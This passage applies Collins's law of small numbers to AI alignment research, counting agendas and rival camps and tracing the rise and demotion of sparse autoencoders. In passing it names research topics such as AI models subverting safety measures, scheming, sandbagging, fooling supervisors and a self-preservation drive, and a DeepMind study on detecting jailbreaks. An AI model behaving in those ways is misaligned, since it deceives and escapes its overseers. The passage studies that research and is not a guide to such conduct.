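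Including every article would not settle the number of clusters either, because the number also depends on the algorithm's resolution setting. The algorithm compares the number of links between two groups with the number expected by chance, multiplied by the setting. Suppose chance would produce 100 links between articles on the mind and articles on language, and the map contains 150. At a setting of 1, the algorithm merges the two groups, since 150 is more than 100. At a setting of 2, it would need more than 200 links to merge them, so it keeps them apart, and the map has one more cluster even though the articles are the same.

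People often leave the setting at 1, a convention unrelated to how many positions a reader can follow. The choice is more obvious in spectral clustering, which the map's author used as a check, because the user enters the number of clusters in advance.

Some classifications offer several levels. One from KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, puts 1,027 papers on management education and business schools in their own class at one level, and in a class of 2,596 papers that also covers journal rankings at the next level up. Neither level is the correct one, but researchers can at least test whether a finding holds when the scale changes. Donghyun Kang did this in a dissertation on collapsing subfields by repeating the estimates with subfields twice as large. This check is sensible for most findings, but it can't help when the finding is the number of groups.

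### A small model of recruitment

Collins attributes the upper limit to recruitment as well as attention. A simple model with invented numbers shows that a limit set by recruitment alone would rise with the number of recruits. If a school needs at least five recruits per generation to survive, a field with 30 recruits per generation can support at most six schools, which is Collins's upper limit, and a field with 600 can support at most 120.

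Ancient philosophy may have been small enough for a shortage of pupils to limit the number of rival schools. Modern research fields are often much larger, so a shortage of recruits alone cannot keep them to six schools.

The result changes if recruits prefer the leading schools. Suppose the largest school attracts half of all recruits, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. With 30 recruits, only two schools get the five they need. With 600, six do, and each further doubling of the field adds one more. These numbers are much closer to Collins's, but only because of the assumption that recruits crowd into a few schools. Limited attention might explain why they do, since students can't join a school they have never heard of. Even then, the maximum number of schools rises slowly as the field grows.

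A fixed ceiling needs a different explanation. Readers might be able to follow only about six rivals, however many people are working. Or a large field might divide into several attention spaces. If 600 recruits split evenly into 20 specialities, each speciality has 30 recruits and room for six schools, which makes 120 schools in all. The undivided field with no limit on attention also had room for 120, so a count across the whole field would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, an observer has to find out who reads and argues with whom, and count the rivals within each readership.

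### Collins's doubts about other fields

Although Collins calls the limit a law, he has been cautious about the number. In 2010 he described his formulations as "still primitive". He thought some version of the law appears to hold in art, music and literature, though the upper limit may be different. Politics seemed to him to work more like a fight, tending to collapse into two factions in a crisis. On markets, he cited the sociologist Harrison White, who argued that a firm needs at least one major rival to define its business. White's work implies that market shares drop sharply beyond about six or eight firms.

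Collins also said that the time period matters. Over a few years there can be many more competitors, as there were among personal computer makers in the 1980s.

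## How to count alignment research agendas

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* is the third edition of the fullest public list of alignment research, published every year since 2023. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, said that the field had "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why", or of which projects people had given up or renamed. The third edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. There seems to be no 2026 edition yet, and the compilers have talked about replacing the annual list with one they update continuously. The consultancy Arb Research produces the list. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2025 edition and also supports some of the work in it.

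The 2025 edition lists about 70 agendas, more than ten times Collins's upper limit. But grouping them into broader categories can give a number well within his range.

### How the compilers define and sort agendas

The catalogue's *Methodology* page says that an agenda can be held together by "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", as well as by shared methods or aims. Only the sociological part has much to do with Collins's theory. The page acknowledges that agendas differ greatly in how far they act as a unit. At the extremes, it describes Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a model, as very coherent, and "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of a model by rewarding better outputs, as leaderless and unselfconscious.

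The compilers collected more than 3,000 links. They searched for papers with phrases such as "AI alignment" in the title or abstract, took all the papers by about 120 safety researchers, and added posts from two online forums, several newsletters and a year of Twitter. They used a language model to filter the links and suggest an agenda for each, but it missed things, so they went through the filtered links again by hand. They also tried having AI build the categories from the papers but didn't like the results, so they revised the previous year's list, splitting or merging many agendas. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the compilers then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

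The catalogue had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but these counts are a poor guide to how fast the field grew. The compilers estimate growth at around 20% a year, which would have turned 200 links into 288 by 2025. Most of the other 500 or so must come from a wider search, and the compilers say they looked harder. Their estimate roughly fits the doubling of full-time researchers between 2022 and 2025, which works out at 26% a year.

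### The effective number of groups

A plain count of agendas treats one with two papers as equal to one with 57. The effective number corrects for this. It is the number of equal-sized groups that would be as concentrated as the unequal groups actually observed:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p₁ is the first group's share of the total, p₂ the second's, and so on. If two groups each have half the papers, the effective number is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, the effective number is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, because the second group is so small. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties in a parliament.

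The 2025 edition lists 772 outputs, mostly papers and blog posts, under 74 agendas in seven families.

| Family | What the work does | Agendas | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Shapes or restrains a model's behaviour, mostly without examining its internals | 25 | 222 | 28.8% |
| White-box safety | Examines or alters a model's internals | 14 | 202 | 26.2% |
| Evaluations | Tests models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 12 | 183 | 23.7% |
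| Theory | Develops concepts and proofs about intelligent agents | 9 | 65 | 8.4% |
| Multi-agent | Deals with several AI systems, or with many people's values | 6 | 62 | 8.0% |
| AI-assisted | Uses AI to supervise or explain other AI | 5 | 25 | 3.2% |
| Safety by construction | Designs systems that come with assurances | 3 | 13 | 1.7% |

The squares of the seven shares add up to about 0.222, so the effective number of families is 1 / 0.222, or 4.5. This is in the middle of Collins's range, so it appears to support the law of small numbers.

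The same formula gives about 42 for the 74 separate agendas, fewer than 74 because the outputs are unevenly spread. The four largest agendas have 168 outputs, more than a fifth of the total: attacks on models to expose bad behaviour (57), sparse coding (44), tests of capability (34) and reverse engineering (33). The figure of 42 is still seven times Collins's upper limit.

Other reasonable groupings give different counts. Evaluations mostly study behaviour from outside, so one could merge them with black-box safety. One could also split black-box safety by the catalogue's subheadings, such as model psychology, better data and goal robustness. Or one could ignore methods and sort agendas by the problem they address, as *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also does. It lists 13 problems, and links 29 agendas to the danger that a model's goals will generalise badly to new situations,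 26 to the danger that a superintelligent system will fool its supervisors, and none to the worry that any plan good enough to prevent catastrophe may be too complex to check.

| Grouping | Groups with any work | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Families, with evaluations merged into black-box safety | 6 | 2.8 |
| The seven families | 7 | 4.5 |
| Families, with black-box safety split into four | 10 | 6.0 |
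| Problems addressed (counting agendas, which can appear more than once) | 12 | 6.6 |
| Separate agendas | 74 | 42 |

The effective number measures how evenly work is spread over a set of categories, but it doesn't measure whether the categories are the right ones. The same problem arose when programs clustered management research and philosophy, though here the compilers chose the level of detail by hand. Officials and scientists writing for governments prefer coarser categories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the making of a trustworthy system into three stages: specifying it, building it and verifying that it works.

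### Why a family is not a school

The black-box family includes agendas with opposing assumptions about how dangerous models are. Work on iterative alignment assumes, in the compilers' summary, that language models "don't seem very dangerous" and that alignment is easier than the relevant capabilities. Work on AI control assumes that a model may be actively trying to subvert its developers' safety measures, and looks for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. They share a family because neither depends on understanding a model's internals. If they belong to rival camps, counting the seven families would miss that rivalry.

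The families also separate people who agree. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth, has its own entry in the AI-assisted family. But several of the 12 outputs listed in the black-box family under using existing models to align new ones are also about debate. Moving that whole entry to the AI-assisted family raises the effective number only from 4.5 to 4.7, so the misfiling barely affects the calculation, though it would matter a good deal if the families were treated as groups of allies.

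A family of agendas can gain or lose members even when researchers keep doing the same work. In 2024 the catalogue's main division was between understanding models and controlling them, and it listed activation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to steer its behaviour, under control. In 2025 the main division became white-box versus black-box, so the catalogue grouped activation engineering with interpretability. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) had already expressed doubts about its categories, noting that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous".

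The compilers also say that the 2025 agendas are "less charisma-based and more about solution type". This remark appears in a list of changes to the taxonomy, so it describes how the agendas were classified and isn't evidence that leading personalities now matter less in alignment. The 2024 headings included "Anthropic: Bowman/Perez", "Krueger Lab Mila" and "Timaeus: Developmental interpretability", after two researchers, a laboratory and a nonprofit. The 2025 edition puts developmental interpretability under "learning dynamics" and leaves Timaeus out of the heading. If anything, the new headings are less useful for testing Collins's theory, because they remove information about who leads whom.

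### Which agendas survive from one edition to the next

Three editions cover too short a period to show whether any agenda can last a generation, but they show how hard it is to tell when one is dead.

*Appendices to the live agendas*, published with the 2023 edition, included a "graveyard" of ideas that seemed inactive. It listed debate, with a note that people now called it something else. The 2025 edition listed debate as an active agenda again, under its old name and with six outputs. The graveyard also included quantilizers, systems that choose at random among the better options instead of always taking the best one. The 2024 and 2025 editions both had an active entry for the broader idea, mild optimisation. Research on limiting an AI system's side effects was in the graveyard too, with a note that it had turned into work on "power aversion".

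Some ideas did fade. HCH, a thought experiment about a person who can consult copies of themselves, was in the 2023 graveyard with a pointer to a related proposal called QACI. QACI had its own entry in 2024, with two named researchers and $55,000 in announced funding, but has none among the agendas with public outputs in 2025. Cyborgism, which aimed to make alignment researchers more productive by pairing them closely with language models, also had an entry in 2024 and none in 2025. People could still be working on either, perhaps under a broader heading.

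Agendas change names more often than they disappear, at least among the cases that are easy to follow. "Transluce", named after a nonprofit, became "AI explanations of AIs", with nearly the same description. "ARC Theory: Formalizing heuristic arguments" became "heuristic explanations". "Eliciting model anomalies" seems to have become "model psychopathology", since both entries are about oddities such as the reversal curse, a model's tendency to learn that A is B without learning that B is A.

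Steve Byrnes was doing the same research in all three editions, but its listing kept changing. He studies how circuits in the brain produce human social instincts and whether something similar could work in AI. The 2023 edition called this "social-instinct AGI". *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* left it out until Byrnes pointed out the omission in a comment under the review, and the 2025 edition called it "brainlike-AGI safety". A historian comparing only the headings might think that one agenda had ended and another had begun. The 2024 edition estimated the agenda's full-time staff at one, so by Collins's standard it is not a school unless Byrnes finds successors, however long it stays on the list.

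An agenda can also continue after the team that made it famous disbands. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, broke up in 2024. When a reader questioned why the catalogue still treated the agenda as active, one of the compilers replied that others were carrying it on. The 2025 edition lists no successor to the team at OpenAI, but it includes four outputs on weak-to-strong generalisation, the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The 2024 edition had placed this topic under the same heading as Superalignment.

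By contrast, the 2024 edition describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a governance organisation and therefore out of scope. The institute had moved from technical research to policy, but it had not changed its mind about how dangerous advanced AI would be. So the catalogue left out the most prominent organisation holding the orthodox view, even though the institute was still arguing for that view in public.

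The counts are also hard to compare because the compilers split and merge entries. Evaluations had three entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025, when the compilers decided the subject was large enough to need its own family. Tests for deception, scheming and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) now have separate entries, though each is unlikely to develop its own doctrine and followers. The compilers seem to have merged some theory entries. The 2025 entry for agent foundations covers agency and the strength of optimisation, which had separate entries in 2024.

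Counting the headings that disappeared would therefore overstate how many agendas ended. A better measure would be whether the people named in each entry, or anyone they trained, were still doing similar work five or ten years later. This is closer to how Collins studied philosophers.

### Missing work and missing people

The catalogue covers only public work, and mainly work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about. The 2024 edition excluded exploratory research without a manifesto. This probably hides new positions more than established ones, because an early position may exist mostly in conversations and private documents. Work inside AI companies can also be missing, because companies decide what to publish. The compilers warn that omission is weak evidence about a paper's or researcher's importance.

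Some of the catalogue's entries also contain errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a consultancy that tries out neglected ideas in alignment, reported that the titles of all three of its listed outputs were invented, although the links led to real work under other names. A listed critique of its approach didn't exist, and its link was a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. These errors don't change the output count, but they are a reason to distrust descriptions that no specialist has checked. Less seriously, the list of attacks on models includes two items twice, so its 57 outputs are really 55, and one of those is a funder's description of research it would like to support.

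Counting outputs instead of people causes the largest distortion. The compilers estimate that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment "in some sense", mostly in the teams at AI companies that refine models after their initial training. Yet the two entries on adjusting models during and after that initial training have only 18 outputs between them, while Byrnes's agenda, with perhaps one full-time researcher, has six. An output count therefore makes iterative alignment three times the size of Byrnes's agenda, when its staff is hundreds of times larger.

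This could greatly change the effective number. If one group has half of a field's people, its squared share alone is 0.25, so the effective number can't exceed four, however many groups the rest form. Whether iterative alignment is that large depends on whether the engineers who make chatbots more helpful and polite count as alignment researchers. The usual estimate of 600 full-time technical safety researchers must leave most of them out, because otherwise fewer than 100 people would be left to do everything else in the catalogue.

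## How to tell rival camps from research agendas

People on opposite sides of an argument can work on the same research agenda. To find out how many rival positions alignment research has, an observer therefore has to count camps rather than the catalogue's 74 agendas.

### Five tests for a camp

A group of researchers is a camp if it has:

1. Its own statement of the problem. An agenda needs only a task, such as detecting deception. Members of a camp share a view of why AI is dangerous and what would count as making it safe.
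2. Opponents whom its members name.
3. Its own recruits, who join because they accept the view and not only because they need a job.
4. Its own meeting places or outlets.
5. Its own money, which a rival cannot withdraw.

The second test comes from Collins's point that people who take a position need something to deny. The last three come from his view that schools need pupils, meetings and money to survive.

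Justen uses a similar definition in *A guide to the AI tribes*. Members of a tribe see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core beliefs, feel camaraderie, and have events, funders or forums in common. This definition doesn't require a tribe to have opponents or recruits, so a group of like-minded friends could be a tribe without being one of Collins's rival schools.

Most agendas fail these tests. Sparse coding, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, is one of the largest agendas in the catalogue, but researchers can use it whether they want superintelligence built or banned.

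### Applying the tests

The table applies the tests to seven candidates. "Partly" means that the evidence is mixed or that the group shares the resource with a rival.

| Candidate | Problem | Opponents | Recruits | Meetings or outlets | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who want development stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| The safety network around Coefficient Giving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
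| Company teams aligning current models | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Theorists of superintelligent agents | Shared | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Researchers of many-agent and social failure | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI ethics researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People who treat AI as ordinary technology | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

AI ethics is the clearest case. Its researchers study how AI reproduces existing injustices, and many think safety researchers distract attention from people AI already harms. They have their own institutes, funding and conferences, such as the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. But AI ethics may be a neighbouring field rather than a camp within alignment, so whether it counts depends on where the observer draws the boundary.

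The people who want development stopped include many followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since about 2001. They win converts. One of them, who wrote the strategy essay *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, spent about three and a half years on alignment theory before switching to efforts to stop the race. The essay says that far more money goes to making a race safer than to stopping it. Opponents come to argue with the group on LessWrong, its main forum.

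Justen, who works at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, distinguishes Yudkowsky's followers from the network around Coefficient Giving, which has spent more than $530 million on risks from advanced AI. Many people in this network hope that a cautious company at the frontier can do essential research and warn governments, while people close to Yudkowsky accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy for racing at all. The network passes every test, but it isn't fully independent of Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky went to work there in 2025.

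The company teams have plenty of money and staff, but it is less clear that they share a view. The catalogue's compilers call their day-to-day work leaderless. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly diverging over how to manage safety risks. The teams also hire many people trained elsewhere. One safety leader complained in a 2026 survey that most AI safety fellowships serve as internship programmes for the companies.

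Theorists of superintelligent agents mostly describe the problem in the same way as the people who want AI development stopped, and some have moved from theory to campaigning for a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this move as an organisation. The theorists' work therefore looks more like a research agenda within the camp that wants development stopped than a separate camp.

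Researchers on many-agent and social failure study what could go wrong between AI systems, or in society, even if each system does what its owner wants. A commenter who claimed to belong to this group admitted that the group was not yet well defined. Other groups are taking up some of its concerns. In the same 2026 survey, 43 of 59 safety leaders wanted more resources devoted to the risk that people will use AI to seize power.

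Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They have a distinct position and well-known opponents, but Justen says nobody holds conferences or spends millions to build a community around their view.

Within alignment, only the network around Coefficient Giving passes all five tests. The people who want development stopped come close, but they share their main forum with their opponents and have much less money. The company teams are a weaker candidate, and AI ethics passes every test but may belong to another field. A strict count therefore gives one camp, or two with AI ethics, and a lenient count gives up to four. Collins's law would allow four lasting schools. These counts rest on rough judgements, though, and other people have counted differently.

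### Two communities in the conference papers

The count based on the most data finds two groups. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out authors with only one paper in the collection.

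Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations joined people on the same side, either safety or ethics. Their figures imply that random collaboration would give only about 50%. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

This is good evidence that the communities are separate, but it can't show that there are only two. Roytburg and Miller started with two lists of keywords, so they could not have found a third community or a split within safety. Of the 4,564 authors in their network, 2,328 (just over half) had a mixed record. Yet the overall figure of 83.1% fits the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) exactly if every author belongs to one side or the other. The calculation therefore seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign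 each of them to a side.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that contact between the communities depends on a small elite, since 58.0% of the shortest routes between them pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors and has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

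Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the usual picture of ethics and alignment as opposing sides is a caricature. The large number of mixed authors supports their claim, although people can hold overlapping views and still belong to separate communities.

### Two worldviews in a survey

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received answers from 111 AI experts. Field asked how much they agreed with nine statements, when they thought the world should build artificial general intelligence, and how well they knew various technical terms.

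The answers fell into two patterns. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that someone could always turn them off. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

The correlated answers that Field interprets as two distinct worldviews could also come from a single scale of concern, with people spread evenly along it. Many respondents also combined the two views: 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

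Only about ten respondents (9.3%) were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship. The survey is therefore more useful for learning how other AI researchers see safety than for finding camps within alignment.

### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against a race to superintelligence, divides the safety community itself into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). Camp A thinks that superintelligence is inevitable and that their own company or country should therefore build it first, and safely. Camp B thinks that nobody should race to build it.

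His evidence is two public statements. People from both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign it, and none did.

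Not signing the statement is weak evidence that someone belongs to Camp A. One commenter from OpenAI thought it was too vague to turn into law and feared that a prohibition would push development into secrecy. Another agreed with its first clause but objected to deciding the matter by public opinion. Tegmark also mentions an employee of a leading company who would have signed but feared for their career.

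Other critics rejected the division itself. One commenter wanted to pursue global coordination while also preparing for a rushed race, and did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone. This is a third position of the kind Collins calls a plague on both houses. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that stopping the race and making it safer are compatible, and that asking people to choose a side could make them less willing to support both. Another commenter replied that the disagreement was a real conflict, and that calling it a difference of opinion hid this.

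Anthropic's recent conduct is hard to fit into Tegmark's scheme. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the company's call in June 2026 for the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research. By August, according to Axios, Anthropic was saying it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

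### Longer lists

An analysis of Twitter found five groups. Only two, safety pragmatists and people who expect catastrophe, are mainly about safety. The others are people who want to build more capable systems quickly, supporters of open-source AI, and sceptics who doubt that current methods will lead to general intelligence. The analysis began with about 50 hand-picked accounts and found more through data on who followed whom, leaving out organisations and anyone with over 300,000 followers. AI then summarised the views of about 740 accounts from 400,000 tweets and grouped the summaries.

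The same project used AI to find the main disagreements in about 20 essays and reports on the future of AI. It found five, including whether progress will be fast or slow and whether alignment is solvable. Each had two sides, which gives 32 possible combinations of views. If only a few of these combinations have many supporters, friendship and loyalty may help explain it, along with logic.

Two commenters on the 2026 survey of safety leaders together listed six clusters. One complained that the survey had sampled mainly a single cluster, based around effective altruism and two shared offices, and guessed that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk. The other named five more: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the campaigners at Pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers, people working on many-agent and social failure, and Anthropic. The second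 commenter did not claim that Anthropic's cluster had a coherent worldview, so the list partly groups people by where they work.

Accounts of the wider public debate also disagree on the number of camps. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* counts three factions. Justen describes four current tribes: AI safety, AI ethics, the pro-business "Tech Right" and the populist wing of Donald Trump's movement. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and rejects the idea of two opposing sides.

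### Why the counts differ

| Source | People covered | Method | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Authors of 6,442 conference papers | Two keyword lists, then co-authorship | 2 |
| Field | 111 AI experts | Correlated survey answers | 2 |
| Tegmark | The AI safety community | One policy question | 2 |
| Schneier on Security | Public debate | Commentators' judgement | 3 |
| Justen | Public debate, mostly American | Four criteria and personal judgement | 4 |
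| Twitter analysis | About 740 accounts | Views summarised and grouped by AI | 5 |
| Comments on the 2026 survey | People concerned about existential risk | Commenters' judgement | 6 |

Roytburg and Miller, Tegmark, and Field each describe two camps, but not the same two. Roytburg and Miller separate safety from ethics. Tegmark divides the safety side into people who want to stop the race and people who want to win it safely. Field mainly separates people who worry about uncontrollable AI (the "agent" view) from people who don't (the "tool" view), so both of Tegmark's camps could hold the "agent" view. Together, these divisions give at least four groups: ethics researchers, experts who hold the "tool" view, and Tegmark's two camps.

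The choice of whom to survey can even reverse a result. The research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) asked 14 researchers and a wider online community whether preventing extreme suffering was a better use of extra effort than preventing existential catastrophe. On a scale from −5 to +5, the researchers averaged +1.2 and the community −1.2. A reader pointed out that about half the researchers specialised in animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, which is far from typical of alignment researchers. The same reader also found it hard to say where the alignment community ends.

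Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested a more basic reason for the disagreement, which is that factional divides are "fractal", meaning that each faction contains smaller factions. The people who want development stopped, for example, include some who would allow superintelligence once it was safe and some who would never allow it. Ngo was replying to people who wanted to treat the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the network around Coefficient Giving as entirely separate. He compared the two to Episcopalians and Baptists, whose differences matter more to insiders than to anyone else.

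Ngo proposed judging a division by how fiercely the two sides fight and how many policies they share. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that the fighting was worse than Ngo thought. Habryka said he had taken steps, within reasonable bounds, to get the effective altruism community to shut down or disappear.

If divisions are fractal, the number of camps depends on the scale at which they are counted. The five tests can set that scale, because a division counts only if the groups on both sides pass all five. People who would allow superintelligence if it were safe and people who would never allow it currently want much the same policies and have the same opponents, so they count as one group. The tests make the count less arbitrary, but someone must still judge how separate two groups' funding or meetings have to be.

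### Politics and the number two

Collins suggests that politics in a crisis, like a fight, collapses into two factions because people seem unable to follow more than one conflict at once, so they set other disagreements aside. Skilled politicians use this to turn some of their enemies into temporary allies.

This happened in 2025, when allies of the Tech Right tried to stop American states from regulating AI. Justen describes how the populist Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley were on the same side as Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The Senate rejected the measure 99 to 1. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a growing movement of AI sceptics who worry about both immediate harms and existential threats. Researchers concerned with these two kinds of risk seldom write papers together, but their political supporters can still work together.

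Political arguments can also have two sides without dividing people neatly into two camps. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) contrasts a case for slowing down with a case for racing China, and says that many of the most powerful people involved want to believe both.

Tegmark's two camps may therefore reflect political conflict more than the structure of alignment research. People can only sign a petition or refuse, and two people who refuse may have little else in common. The two sides of a campaign shouldn't count as evidence of how many schools the research will support.

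### A field younger than one generation

The biggest objection to applying Collins's law to alignment is that the field is too young. If we count from 2000, alignment will complete its first 33-year generation in 2033 and its second in 2066. If we count from 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority, the dates are 2049 and 2082.

No count made in 2026 can therefore confirm or refute the law. Four camps might all disappear, and ten might shrink to six.

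A defender of the comparison could use a shorter generation, since a doctoral student may be supervising students within ten years. But there is good reason to keep Collins's generation of roughly a working life, which is long enough to show whether a position outlasts its main advocate. Yudkowsky is still the best-known advocate of stopping development, so that position hasn't yet had to outlast him.

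For now, the law supports only a conditional forecast. If alignment has eight or ten camps, several should eventually stop finding recruits, but if it has three or four, there is no reason under the law to expect any to disappear. An observer could test this by recording which groups pass the five tests now and checking again decades later.

By then, people may no longer be doing most of the research. In the 2026 survey of safety leaders, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI will be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Alignment's first generation also ends in 2033 on the earlier count. If AI systems take over alignment research as well, a camp could continue without human pupils, and Collins's historical evidence would be a poor guide to how many camps could survive.

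## Whether alignment behaves like a fast-moving science or a field of factions

Collins does not expect every field to sustain rival schools in the same way. In his 2002 essay, he applied the law of small numbers to philosophy, the humanities and the social sciences, and set aside the question of how far natural scientists have reached consensus. Any forecast about which alignment camps will last therefore assumes that alignment is more like philosophy than like chemistry. If alignment researchers can settle their disputes, today's camps could disappear for that reason, not because of crowding.

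### How Collins explains scientific consensus

In 1994 Collins tried to explain why natural scientists agree with each other so much more than sociologists do. He argued that since about the seventeenth century, natural scientists in Europe have moved quickly on to new discoveries while coming to agree on the earlier ones. He calls this rapid-discovery science.

Collins attributes the seventeenth-century change in natural science to research technology, meaning equipment or techniques that scientists could modify again and again to produce new phenomena. Each improvement to the telescope, for example, let astronomers see things that nobody had seen before. Observation can't explain the change, because people made empirical studies of nature long before then. Scientific method can't explain it either, since social scientists collect plenty of data and try to follow the same rules of evidence,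 yet they go on disagreeing. Collins also rejects the idea that they disagree because social topics are too political.

When scientists have research technology, they earn more prestige by using it to make the next discovery than by arguing about the last one, so ambitious scientists leave old disputes behind. Social scientists have no comparable line of equipment, and Collins thought they would probably never make rapid discoveries without one.

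He thought the social sciences might get it from microsociology, the close study of how people interact, or from artificial intelligence. In the early 1990s he had sketched a sociological AI, and *My syllabus on Artificial Social Intelligence (draft)*, a seminar outline, describes that approach as newly practical. Collins thought of AI as an instrument for sociologists. For alignment researchers, a language model is both the instrument and the thing they study, and they can copy, retrain and examine it as often as they can afford.

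If scientists agree partly because they have moved on to new problems, as Collins argues, their agreement doesn't show that they answered the hard questions. *Science is a Small-Numbers Operation, After All* (2007), a blog post on his book, says that scientists crowd into problems with a solution in reach, which aren't necessarily the most important ones, and leave the slower problems to fewer groups. The post also argues that the law of small numbers still holds in a fast-moving science, but separately for each problem. A few groups compete, one finds the answer, and they all move to another problem. A rival position might then last two years rather than two generations.

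### Signs of rapid discovery

Collins thinks people quarrel over who made a discovery first only in fields where they agree on what counts as a discovery and where reputations form quickly. In other fields, they accuse others more vaguely of being unoriginal. He recalls that some sociologists in the 1970s called a rival movement's claims ridiculous but also complained that the topic was already theirs.

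Researchers in a fast science should also drop failed methods quickly. Collins says schools with secure funding can survive any level of criticism, so the most informative case is a well-funded group that gives up its own approach. Researchers should also agree on past results well enough to build on them. In machine learning, another sign of a fast science is a shared benchmark, a standard test that lets someone show that one method beats another without first winning an argument about what the field is for.

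### The rise and demotion of sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each activation as a sum of just a few of them. Developers train it to minimise

reconstruction error + λ × (a penalty for using many dictionary entries)

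where a larger λ forces it to use fewer entries. Researchers hope that each entry will match a concept the model uses, such as "legal language" or "flattery". But nothing in the formula rewards that directly, and nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check the dictionary against.

*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* dates the excitement to 2023 and especially 2024. Researchers produced many variants, with different ways of choosing how many entries to use. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that few studies rigorously compared the method with standard alternatives. Most measured things like reconstruction error instead.

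In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test of whether they could detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguise a request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included unfamiliar jailbreaks.

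A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector based on a single dictionary entry could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed those differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes too.

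The DeepMind team said this result alone would not have changed its plans, but other negative results were arriving at the same time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data. The two projects weren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The DeepMind team made fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. By December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the change as a search for impact on today's models.

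The team had secure funding and had put a great deal of work into autoencoders, but it changed course about 18 months after the first prominent results because a method that needed fewer resources did better. This is close to what Collins would expect in a fast-moving science.

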